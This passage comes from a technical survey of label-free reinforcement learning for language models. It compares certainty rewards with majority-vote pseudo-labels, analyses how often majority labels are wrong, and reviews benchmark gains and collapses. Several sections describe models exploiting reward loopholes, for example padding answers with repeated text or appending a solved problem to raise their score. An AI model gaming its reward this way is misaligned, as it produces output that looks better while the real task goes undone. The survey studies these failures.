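| Intuitor | 7 | 7,500 problems from MATH | Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters |

RENT improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model with a reward that checked only whether the answer was in the required format. This format reward reached 77.4% and 15.6%, so format explains less than half of each gain. It explains more of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GPQA, where RENT raised the score from 22.5% to 40.0% and the format reward alone raised it to 34.0%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same benchmark, the format reward did slightly better than RENT.

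The token version of EM-RL raised the base model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%, and the sequence version raised it to 41.6%. Training with gold labels gave 42.1% with GRPO and 43.9% with RLOO. A reward based on the share of attempts giving the same answer, close to EMPO's, reached 40.7%. On two coding benchmarks, the token version raised the score from 22.3% to 27.0%, compared with 27.5% for RLOO with labels. These runs stopped early based on performance on a validation set. Someone adapting a model to unlabelled questions might not have such a set to choose the stopping point, which matters a lot for rewards that eventually damage the model.

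After 10 or 20 steps of RLSC on the AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME, which is four more problems out of 30. It also improved from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500, which it had not trained on. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 35.6% to 62.4% on MATH-500 but fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA, with both GPQA scores below random guessing. Li and colleagues say that the original Qwen model often failed to function properly in their evaluation, so better formatting probably accounts for part of the improvement.

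RLSC's results are also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues add a small constant, for example 0.1, to each response's probability before using it as a weight. A 300-token response whose tokens have an average probability of about 0.95 has a total probability of roughly 0.0000002, so almost all of its weight comes from the constant. The same is true of other long responses, so they all get nearly equal weight. Giving equal weight to every response a model samples has no effect on average, since the probabilities must still add up to 1. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewarding certainty. Li and colleagues left a full test of the constant to later work.

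Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, while GRPO with gold labels raised it to 63.6%. Training on mathematics with Intuitor also improved the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with gold labels lowered it to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward covering the whole response and not just the final answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500, but it initially produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts, so much of that gain came from learning to respond coherently.

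Larger models needed a different setup. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 responses per question. Qwen2.5-14B then went from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH-500, slightly above the 75.8% it reached with gold labels. Outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4 points and OLMo-2-7B gained 7, but the Llama-3.2-3B base model stayed near zero.

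Certainty rewards often work quickly. Qwen2.5-3B trained with Intuitor scored 61.8% on MATH-500 after ten updates, slightly more than at the end of training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps, including on a 7-billion-parameter model that its researchers pretrained on decontaminated data. A model can't learn much mathematics from one question without an answer, so these gains more likely come from a general change in how the model writes, such as choosing its most probable tokens more consistently.

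### Certainty compared with agreement

Certainty rewards apply to any text because they don't require a program to extract the final answer or check whether two answers match. They also need fewer responses, because each response has its own certainty score, while a vote among only four responses is unreliable. The methods above use 4 to 16 responses, compared with 64 for TTRL.

A certainty reward can also rank responses that share an answer. If all eight attempts at a problem give 12, an agreement reward has no effect, but the responses still have slightly different scores under RENT or Intuitor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these scores, so eight scores between −0.300 and −0.301 produce the same advantages as eight scores spread in the same proportions between −0.1 and −0.9. The model therefore keeps receiving full-sized updates on a question it already answers consistently,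 and training doesn't slow down by itself. These updates can only reward differences in wording, length or reasoning, though that could favour the clearer solution.

The main disadvantage compared with voting is that a certainty reward doesn't check attempts against each other. In the earlier worked example, the single response ending in 31 would get the largest reward if it had the highest certainty, even though no other attempt supports it. A certainty score also mixes confidence in the mathematics with confidence in the phrasing, which a vote largely ignores. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make RENT fail catastrophically and that using it in the real world without safeguards could be dangerous.

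In the RENT paper's own comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT averaged 57.7% across five benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for the paper's reimplementation of TTRL and 55.5% for Intuitor. RENT's entire lead over TTRL comes from AIME, a set of 30 problems on which RENT scored 27.0% and TTRL 17.2%. The two have nearly the same average on the other four benchmarks. The paper's listed settings also give five samples per question, far fewer than TTRL normally uses for its vote.

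### Short answers under raw probability

A response's probability is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so adding a token cannot raise it. The next table compares one 10-token answer with two 100-token answers.

| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, each with probability 0.90 | 0.35 | −1.05 | −0.105 |
| 100 tokens, each with probability 0.90 | 0.000027 | −10.5 | −0.105 |
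| 100 tokens, each with probability 0.98 | 0.13 | −2.02 | −0.020 |

When the reward is the probability of the whole response, a ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token gets about 13,000 times the reward of a 100-token answer with the same probability per token. The short answer can still get more reward when the model is much more certain of every token in the long one, which would need a probability of about 0.99 per token to tie. If seven of eight responses show their working over 100 tokens and the eighth guesses in ten, GRPO gives the guess an advantage close to the maximum of +2.65.

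He and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO competition problems with five different rewards, tuning the settings for each. When the reward was raw probability, the model became more certain, but its responses became far too short. Rewarding log-probability doesn't remove the problem, since a longer response also has a lower log-probability. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

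Agarwal and colleagues got good results with the same log-probability reward. They used a larger model specialised in mathematics, set the learning rate to $10^{-6}$, and stopped early. Zhao and colleagues apparently used a rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, thirty times higher. The formula's length bias therefore doesn't ruin every run, but it gives the model an easy way to raise its reward if training is long or aggressive enough. Li and colleagues noticed shorter answers after RLSC training and presented them as a benefit. That may be right after ten training steps, when the model drops redundant working, but the reward would also favour dropping working that the model needs.

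### Repetition under averaged entropy

Dividing by length removes the penalty on long responses but creates a different loophole, because the model can raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, so RENT's reward is −0.5. The model then adds 100 tokens that repeat one phrase, with an average entropy of 0.02 because the repetition makes them easy to predict. The reward, now averaged over 200 tokens, rises to −0.26 although the solution is the same. If RENT summed the entropies instead, the reward would fall from −50 to −52.

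In experiments by He and colleagues, rewards based on averaged token entropy and on averaged log-probability both led to repetition. The second reward is EM-RL's sequence reward divided by length, so the result doesn't apply directly to EM-RL's own formulas, which sum over tokens. He and colleagues suggest that averaging log-probability would likely fix the short answers seen under raw probability, but that reward led to repetition in their own comparison. Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which wrote overly long responses when they averaged the log-probability.

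The starting model affects how soon repetition takes over. Qwen2.5-1.5B already repeated itself often before Zhao and colleagues trained it with negative entropy as the reward, and after a few updates it produced the same character for every prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy with the entropy reward as with Intuitor, but its accuracy then declined steadily while its responses grew longer. RENT's published results come from instruction-tuned models, which are less likely to repeat themselves before this training begins.

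### Why self-certainty degrades more slowly

He et al. found that self-certainty and majority voting were the most stable rewards. Neither collapsed during one pass through the training problems, but with longer training nearly every setting they tried eventually lost accuracy. They explain that self-certainty pushes the model away from a uniform distribution without directly rewarding the most probable response. In the "torn between two" case, the model gets a high self-certainty score for ruling out the implausible tokens while keeping two candidates open, whereas entropy and log-probability would both push it to settle on one.

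But self-certainty is still an average over tokens, so highly predictable padding can raise it. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the reward. Around the hundredth update, the model began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. In the same experiment, this did not happen when the model being trained also computed the reward. The scorer then changed along with the responses, so a fixed weakness was harder to exploit. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's habit of starting on unrelated problems did appear with the updated scorer, and only the new prompt and training settings stopped it.

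## Two ways the majority answer can be wrong

An agreement reward makes the pseudo-label more probable, whether or not it is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, distinguishes two sources of wrong labels. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, in which case it would win the vote even with unlimited samples. Or the most probable answer may be right, but a different answer happens to win in a limited sample. More sampling helps only in the second case.

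### Separating the two errors

Take a question with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the chance that one sampled answer is correct. With unlimited samples, the more probable answer would win the vote. Call it the long-run majority. The analysis uses two quantities:

$$B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the long-run majority is wrong } (p < 1/2) \\ 0 & \text{if it is right } (p > 1/2) \end{cases}$$

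$$V_m = \Pr(\text{a vote among } m \text{ samples misses the long-run majority})$$

Wang and colleagues call $B$ the population-majority bias and $V_m$ the finite-rollout variation. If $U_m$ is the chance that the pseudo-label is wrong, then

$$U_m = (1-B)\,V_m + B\,(1-V_m)$$

When the model's long-run majority answer is right, $B$ is 0 and the label is wrong only if the sample majority differs from that answer, so $U_m = V_m$. When the long-run majority answer is wrong, $B$ is 1 and the label is right only if the sample majority differs from it, so $U_m = 1 - V_m$.

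The bound on $V_m$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Score each sampled answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The expected average is $p$. If $p$ is above 1/2, the vote can go wrong only if the average falls to 1/2 or lower, a shortfall of at least $p - 1/2$. The inequality then gives

$$V_m \le \exp\left(-2m\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

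Swapping the two answers gives the same bound for $p$ below 1/2. Because the formula squares the distance between $p$ and 1/2, halving that distance quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions on which the long-run majority is wrong. If $p$ is at least $\gamma$ away from 1/2 on every question, the expected share of wrong pseudo-labels is within $\exp(-2m\gamma^2)$ of $\alpha$. Label accuracy therefore approaches $1 - \alpha$ as $m$ grows, and more samples from the same model can't raise it above that.

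### Exact figures for 33 and 65 samples

The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of a wrong label. The last column shows Hoeffding's bound on $V_m$, which is the same for $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.4$.

| Samples in the vote | Wrong label at $p = 0.6$ | Wrong label at $p = 0.4$ | Bound on $V_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% | 90% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% | 52% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% | 27% |
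| 129 | 1% | 99% | 8% |

Going from 33 samples to 65 cuts the chance of a wrong label from about 12% to about 5% when $p = 0.6$, but raises it from 88% to 95% when $p = 0.4$. The bound is loose at these sample sizes, so it is more useful for showing how fast sampling error shrinks than for choosing a number of samples.

The effect of drawing more samples on a whole test set depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions have $p = 0.6$ and half have $p = 0.4$, expected label accuracy is exactly 50% for every odd number of samples. If 30% have $p = 0.6$ and 70% have $p = 0.4$, going from 33 samples to 65 lowers expected label accuracy from about 35% to 32%.

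Haoyu Wang and colleagues compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 samples while adapting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to the AMC problems. With more samples, label accuracy fluctuated less and test accuracy improved more steadily. This fits the theory, since voting over more samples should reduce the part of the error that comes from sampling.

Before TTRL, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) used the binomial account to explain plain majority voting, including why it converges slowly when $p$ is close to 1/2. A wrong majority answer matters more in training, because it also changes the model that generates the answers for the next vote.

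### Why outputs alone cannot expose a wrong majority

The columns for $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.4$ can describe the same model. Suppose it answers 12 on 60% of attempts and 7 on the other 40%. Then $p = 0.6$ if the gold label is 12, and $p = 0.4$ if it is 7. The sampled answers, token probabilities and certainty scores are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these outputs cannot tell the cases apart.

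*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) proves a general version of this for models that list the objects in an image. If two possible states of the world lead to the same distribution of outputs, any rule based on outputs alone accepts a given report equally often in both. So no such rule could accept the report 95% of the time when it is right and only 5% of the time when it is wrong.

Some methods estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from how often they agree, but this requires extra assumptions, for example that the classifiers' errors are only weakly related. Repeated samples from one model fit that assumption badly because the model may favour the same wrong answer each time.

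Logical contradictions can also expose some errors. A model that accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72 must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such pairs of claims to find errors that two models share. In one example, the check confirms six errors without labels but can't distinguish four others from agreement on the truth. An ordinary vote on the final number of a competition problem includes no such check.

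Gold labels make it easy to measure how often the majority is wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, sampled nine answers to each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. Nine samples are too few to separate the two errors cleanly, so some of these wrong majorities could disappear in a larger vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

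### More than two possible answers

A correct answer can win with well under half the votes. In the earlier example, it won with 25 of 64 attempts, but under the two-answer analysis the majority vote would be wrong.

This happens often with weak models. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of problems, but it made up more than half the samples on only 20%. Voting accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples, even though at least one of the 256 answers was correct on 88% of problems.

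With many answers, $B$ depends on whether the correct answer is the most probable one, rather than on whether $p$ exceeds 1/2. The decomposition still holds if it is. If a wrong answer is the most probable, a sample whose vote misses that answer may still produce another wrong one, so the chance of a wrong label is at least $1 - V_m$.

The Hoeffding bound holds when $p$ is above 1/2, because an answer with more than half the votes always wins, but it can fail badly when $p$ is below 1/2. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.29, and the rest is scattered among other answers. For 65 samples, the formula bounds the error probability at 0.6%, but the wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one about 43% of the time.

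Another step in the proof works only when a question has two possible answers. Wang and colleagues analyse Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. Their bound on the trained model's error includes the average of $U_m$, a term that more training pairs don't reduce. With two possible answers, any pair of responses that disagree contains exactly one correct response, but with more, both can be wrong, and the gold label then can't be used to rank them.

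A replacement for the sampling bound uses the gap $\delta$ between the probabilities of the two leading answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, show that for $k$ possible answers, of which one is the most probable,

$$V_m \le (k-1)\exp\left(-\frac{m\delta^2}{2}\right)$$

With two answers, $\delta$ is twice the distance of $p$ from 1/2, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

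For open-ended questions, $k$ may be unknown or very large. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for when to stop sampling that doesn't need $k$. The number of samples it requires depends mainly on $\delta$ and the probability of the leading answer. Like the bound, the test certifies which answer the model favours, and Ota and colleagues distinguish this from certifying that the answer is correct.

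### Vote share on the AMC problems

Someone adapting a model to unlabelled questions can observe the vote share, which is the fraction of sampled answers that match the pseudo-label, but not $p$ or $\delta$. The vote share varied widely across problems in the AMC measurements by Haoyu Wang and colleagues with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, so the same number of samples gives a much steadier label on some problems than on others.

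A second vote is more likely to elect the same answer when the first majority was large. If 31 of 32 answers match, a second vote would almost certainly have the same winner. If two answers split 17 to 15 and those shares are the model's true probabilities, a second vote of 32 would elect the other answer about 30% of the time and tie about 13% of the time. Vote share also tends to overstate the model's preference, because it is always the share of whichever answer won. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the winner's average share among 32 samples is 57%.

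When there are many possible answers, whether the most probable one wins the vote also depends on the runner-up's probability. If the most probable answer has a probability of 40% and the runner-up has 35%, the runner-up gets more votes in about 30% of samples of 64. If twelve other answers have 5% each instead, the most probable answer almost never loses. Its expected vote share is 40% in both cases. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards an answer as correct only if it has both a minimum vote share and a minimum lead over the runner-up.

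### Independent samples from a fixed model

The bounds assume that the samples are independent given the question. Ordinary sampling satisfies this, because the software generates each response separately from the same distribution. Bay and Yearick tested the assumption with five separate runs of the same model. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between runs by little more than the expected sampling noise, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007.

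Some variants of TTRL save computation by branching several responses from a shared beginning. A mistake in that beginning can affect all of them, so 64 branched responses may carry much less information than 64 separate ones. For example, 64 responses with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth about nine independent ones for estimating the model's accuracy, according to Bay and Yearick's formula.

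The analysis also treats training pairs as independent, which is less realistic. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, each question supplies eight pairs that share one pseudo-label, so a wrong label affects all eight. This weakens the bound on the trained model's error, but not the decomposition, which concerns a single vote.

The assumption of a fixed model holds only within one update, because each update changes $p$. Votes from different passes therefore come from different models, and adding them up would not give one large vote. If the weights did stay fixed, two consecutive votes of 33 samples would both be wrong about 1.5% of the time at $p = 0.6$ and about 77% of the time at $p = 0.4$. Sampling errors thus tend to disappear at the next vote, while a wrong long-run majority usually wins again and is rewarded again.

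### Vote share and correctness

Haoyu Wang and colleagues' training method, PC-Dr.DPO, uses vote share as a sign of how stable a label is. They state that vote share doesn't determine whether the label is correct. How well it predicts correctness varies between question sets.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question and grouped the questions by vote share. The table gives the percentage of questions in each group whose most common answer was correct.

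| Vote share | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Qwen, strong agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct, but nearly half of the labels with strong agreement are still wrong. For Llama, agreement doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct, though its single-answer accuracy of 27.3% is barely above chance. The groups contain only 35 to 84 questions each, so small differences between them could be noise.

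Results in mathematics are more favourable. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during TTRL on the 2023 AMC problems and found that labels with high agreement were mostly correct, while those with low agreement were unreliable. One likely reason for the difference is that GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong answers coincide more easily, and its wrong options are designed to look plausible.

Stronger models don't remove the problem. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of frontier models on financial questions, using several rewordings of each question instead of repeated samples. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, so discarding inconsistent answers would have left most of the errors in place. This doesn't mean that most consistent answers were wrong, since Bahuguna notes that the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly.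 *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) similarly found that as models get larger, errors repeated across samples stay as frequent or become more so, while inconsistent errors become rarer.

Vote share also becomes harder to interpret once training starts, because the agreement reward raises it directly. When Haoyu Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to the 2025 AIME problems, the average vote share climbed towards 100% while label accuracy stayed close to zero.

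## Measured gains by model size and benchmark

TTRL raised accuracy in most published runs, even though many pseudo-labels are wrong. Zuo and colleagues adapted six models separately to each of four benchmarks. The table gives pass@1 before and after adaptation, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 | 23.5 → 41.0 |
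| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 | 31.1 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 | 33.8 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 | 32.4 → 51.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 | 53.8 → 64.5 |

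The four Qwen2.5 models are base models, without instruction tuning. Qwen3-8B ran in non-thinking mode, which skips long reasoning before the answer.

All the mathematics scores rose, but the GPQA scores changed little. The largest GPQA gain was 4.9 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. GPQA has 198 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of up to 3.3 points, and most of the changes are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

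### Reading the AIME scores

Zuo and colleagues often quote relative gains, which depend heavily on the starting score. Their headline gain of 211% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME is a rise of 27.3 points from 12.9. Their table lists a 73.6% gain on AIME for Qwen3-8B, which contradicts their statement that all six models improved by at least 105%. Qwen3-8B gained 19.8 points, more than twice as many as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose relative gain was 105%.

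Early versions of the work used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives a single answer per question. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME, or from 5 problems to 13. The revision averages accuracy over 16 sampled answers per question and reports an improvement from 12.9% to 40.2%. The gain in percentage points is about the same, but the relative gain is 211% instead of 159% because the starting score is lower.

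Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's sampled score doubled after training, while its greedy score stayed at 20.0%, so whether the model improved depends on the measure. Training apparently made its sampled answers more like its greedy answers without making the greedy answers more accurate. However, the greedy starting scores come from another group's evaluation, so the settings before and after training may differ.

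TTRL did little on AIME for models that could hardly solve any of the problems. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 1.9% to 2.5%, and Ministral-8B rose from 1.3% to 3.3%. Mistral-Nemo's initial 0.8% is four correct answers out of 480, with 16 answers to each of 30 problems. The same three models gained between 5 and 10 points on MATH-500, where they started at 40% or more. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which was already trained for long reasoning, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME but only from 89.6% to 90.9% on MATH-500.

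A score of 40% on 30 problems has a standard error of up to 9 points as an estimate of the model's accuracy on similar competitions. This matters less to the school in the earlier example, which only wants answers to its own 30 problems. Results also vary between training runs, though perhaps not by much. Zuo and colleagues repeated the AIME experiment three times with a preview of their code and got greedy scores of 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, a difference of one problem.

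### The 2026 re-runs

In 2026, Haoyu Wang and colleagues re-ran TTRL and RENT on five models and six benchmarks to test their own method. They used only instruction-tuned models so that an unfamiliar chat format wouldn't lower the starting scores. They also fixed the training length in advance and scored the final checkpoint, because an operator without gold labels can't see when accuracy begins to fall. Zuo and colleagues, in contrast, say that label-free measures such as vote share help in choosing the best checkpoint.

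The table gives average accuracy over 32 sampled answers, in per cent. A dash marks a run that collapsed before the final checkpoint.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | none | 2.9 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 50.7 | 24.1 | 39.5 |
| | TTRL | 3.3 | – | 33.6 | 62.3 | 23.5 | 10.9 |
| | RENT | 0.0 | – | 19.2 | 55.7 | – | 5.2 |
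| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 6.9 | 2.4 | 34.3 | 63.5 | 29.6 | 53.6 |
| | TTRL | 16.7 | 3.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 | 28.8 | 46.0 |
| | RENT | – | – | – | 56.5 | 7.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 12.2 | 6.1 | 43.1 | 74.0 | 34.3 | 72.4 |
| | TTRL | 20.0 | 17.4 | 52.7 | 79.5 | 36.9 | 76.1 |
| | RENT | 10.0 | 16.7 | 47.6 | – | 33.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | none | 11.1 | 8.0 | 46.8 | 73.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |
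| | TTRL | 19.1 | 15.2 | 53.7 | 77.9 | 28.4 | 65.9 |
| | RENT | 15.8 | 11.5 | 48.6 | 64.8 | 25.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | none | 7.4 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 43.5 |
| | TTRL | 13.3 | – | 29.9 | 57.4 | 27.9 | – |
| | RENT | – | – | – | – | 16.2 | 15.4 |

TTRL finished above the starting score in 23 of the 30 cases, finished below it in 4 and collapsed in 3. RENT finished above it in 7, finished below it in 12 and collapsed in 11.

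Outside the collapsed runs, the worst TTRL score is on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. These questions have up to ten options, so always giving the same letter would score about as well. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

In RENT's original paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 6 points on MATH-500 and 16 on AIME 2024, but in the re-runs the same model collapsed on MATH-500 and dropped from 12.2% to 10.0% on AIME 2024. A certainty reward can evidently raise accuracy on these questions and then erase the gain, so RENT's published gains may depend on stopping training before that happens.

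The two sets of TTRL results aren't directly comparable. Haoyu Wang and colleagues made 240 passes through AIME and 40 through MATH-500, compared with 80 and 10 in the original work. They kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it, took votes among 32 answers instead of 64, and used eight of those answers in each update instead of 32. Any of these changes could affect how often runs fail.

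### What the results show about size

Zuo and colleagues write that TTRL "naturally scales" because larger models vote more accurately, which produces better rewards. The average gain rises from 17.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 23.8 at 7 billion for the Qwen2.5-Math models, and from 14.7 points at 7 billion to 18.7 at 32 billion for the general Qwen2.5 models.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks because the 32-billion-parameter model started below the smaller one on AMC and MATH-500, which suggests that the test conditions understated its ability. After adaptation it led by 0.7 points on AIME and by 2.7 on both AMC and MATH-500, a small lead for a model with more than four times as many parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a much smaller model specialised in mathematics, had a higher average than either.

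The re-runs allow a cleaner comparison of three general Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the gain shrinks with size, from 11.6 to 7.4 to 5.5 points, but larger models also have fewer errors left to fix. TTRL removed a similar share of errors at each size, with 24%, 20% and 21% on MATH-500 and 15%, 16% and 17% on AMC.

Model size made more difference on benchmarks where the small models struggled. On AIME 2025, the smallest model collapsed, the middle one gained 0.9 points and the largest gained 11.3. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the smallest lost 28.6 points, the middle one lost 7.6 and the largest gained 3.7. In these runs, the largest model's main advantage was that adaptation did not make it worse.

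Parameter count alone doesn't predict the outcome. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct improved on all six benchmarks, as did the general 7-billion-parameter model. Starting accuracy doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. On MMLU-Pro, the mathematics model started at 55.2% and gained 10.7 points, while the general 3-billion-parameter model started at 53.6% and lost 7.6 points.

The largest model in either study has 32 billion parameters, and the largest in the re-runs has 7 billion, so they provide no direct evidence about much larger models.

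### Difficulty and unfinished answers

The next table gives the full results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Zuo and colleagues adapted separately to each difficulty level of MATH-500.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 45.4 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 43.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
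| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 40.0 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 26.2 | 1,775 | 783 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 16.8 | 1,751 | 985 |

The model started with similar accuracy on levels 1 and 5, but TTRL removed about 61% of the errors on level 1 and 22% on level 5. A lack of room for improvement therefore can't explain why the gains fall from level 1 to level 5.

Oddly, though, the untrained model did worse on the easiest problems than on levels 2, 3 and 4, and its responses to them were its longest, averaging 2,339 tokens. Easy problems shouldn't need that many, especially since the adapted model used 624. The untrained model probably often kept writing until it hit the limit of 3,072 tokens, either after solving the problem or without ever reaching a final answer. If every response either took about 600 tokens or ran to the limit, an average of 2,339 would mean that about 70% ran to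 the limit.

The level 1 result would then come largely from the model learning to finish its answers. That is useful to anyone who needs the answers, but a different prompt or a standard instruction-tuned model might achieve the same thing without test-time adaptation. The decline from level 1 to level 5 would also have two causes: harder problems are harder to learn, and the easy ones had more to gain from learning to stop.

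### How low were the starting scores?

Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. TTRL took the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. The instruction-tuned version scored 73.2% in the re-runs before any adaptation, and TTRL raised it to 77.9%. Most of the 40-point gain therefore brought the base model to a level its developers had already reached by ordinary training. That training also taught mathematics, so those points didn't necessarily all come from format.

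With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.2% on MATH-500 after test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), close to the 83.6% of its instruction-tuned version. On the harder AIME 2024, it scored 43.3%, compared with 16.7% for the instruction-tuned version. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison seems unfair, because TTRL trained the model on the test questions.

The prompt alone can also change the starting score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts and no training. Accuracy was 49.4% with the default prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another project, and 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before the problem. The share of responses with a readable answer was only about 5 points higher with the Latin text than with the default prompt, so better formatting doesn't fully explain the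 19-point difference in accuracy.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the markers that frame a conversation, substantially lowers the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 base models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, its apparent gains on MATH-500 mostly restored the accuracy the untrained model had with greedy decoding and no template.

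Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven prominent papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including three on rewarding a model's own confidence. In most of them, the reported starting scores were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the original model when evaluated properly. They suggest fixing the answer parser, temperature, token limit and examples in the prompt before crediting the training with any gains. *Spurious Rewards* is among the papers they criticise, so its gains, including those from random rewards, may be measured from too low a starting score.

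The re-runs partly address this objection. Instruction-tuned models have much less to learn about chat format, yet TTRL still added 4.7 to 17.1 points on MATH-500 and 6.9 to 11.6 on AMC. These gains are better estimates than the base models' 40-point gains of what adaptation adds to a model someone would deploy.

### Compared with a vote

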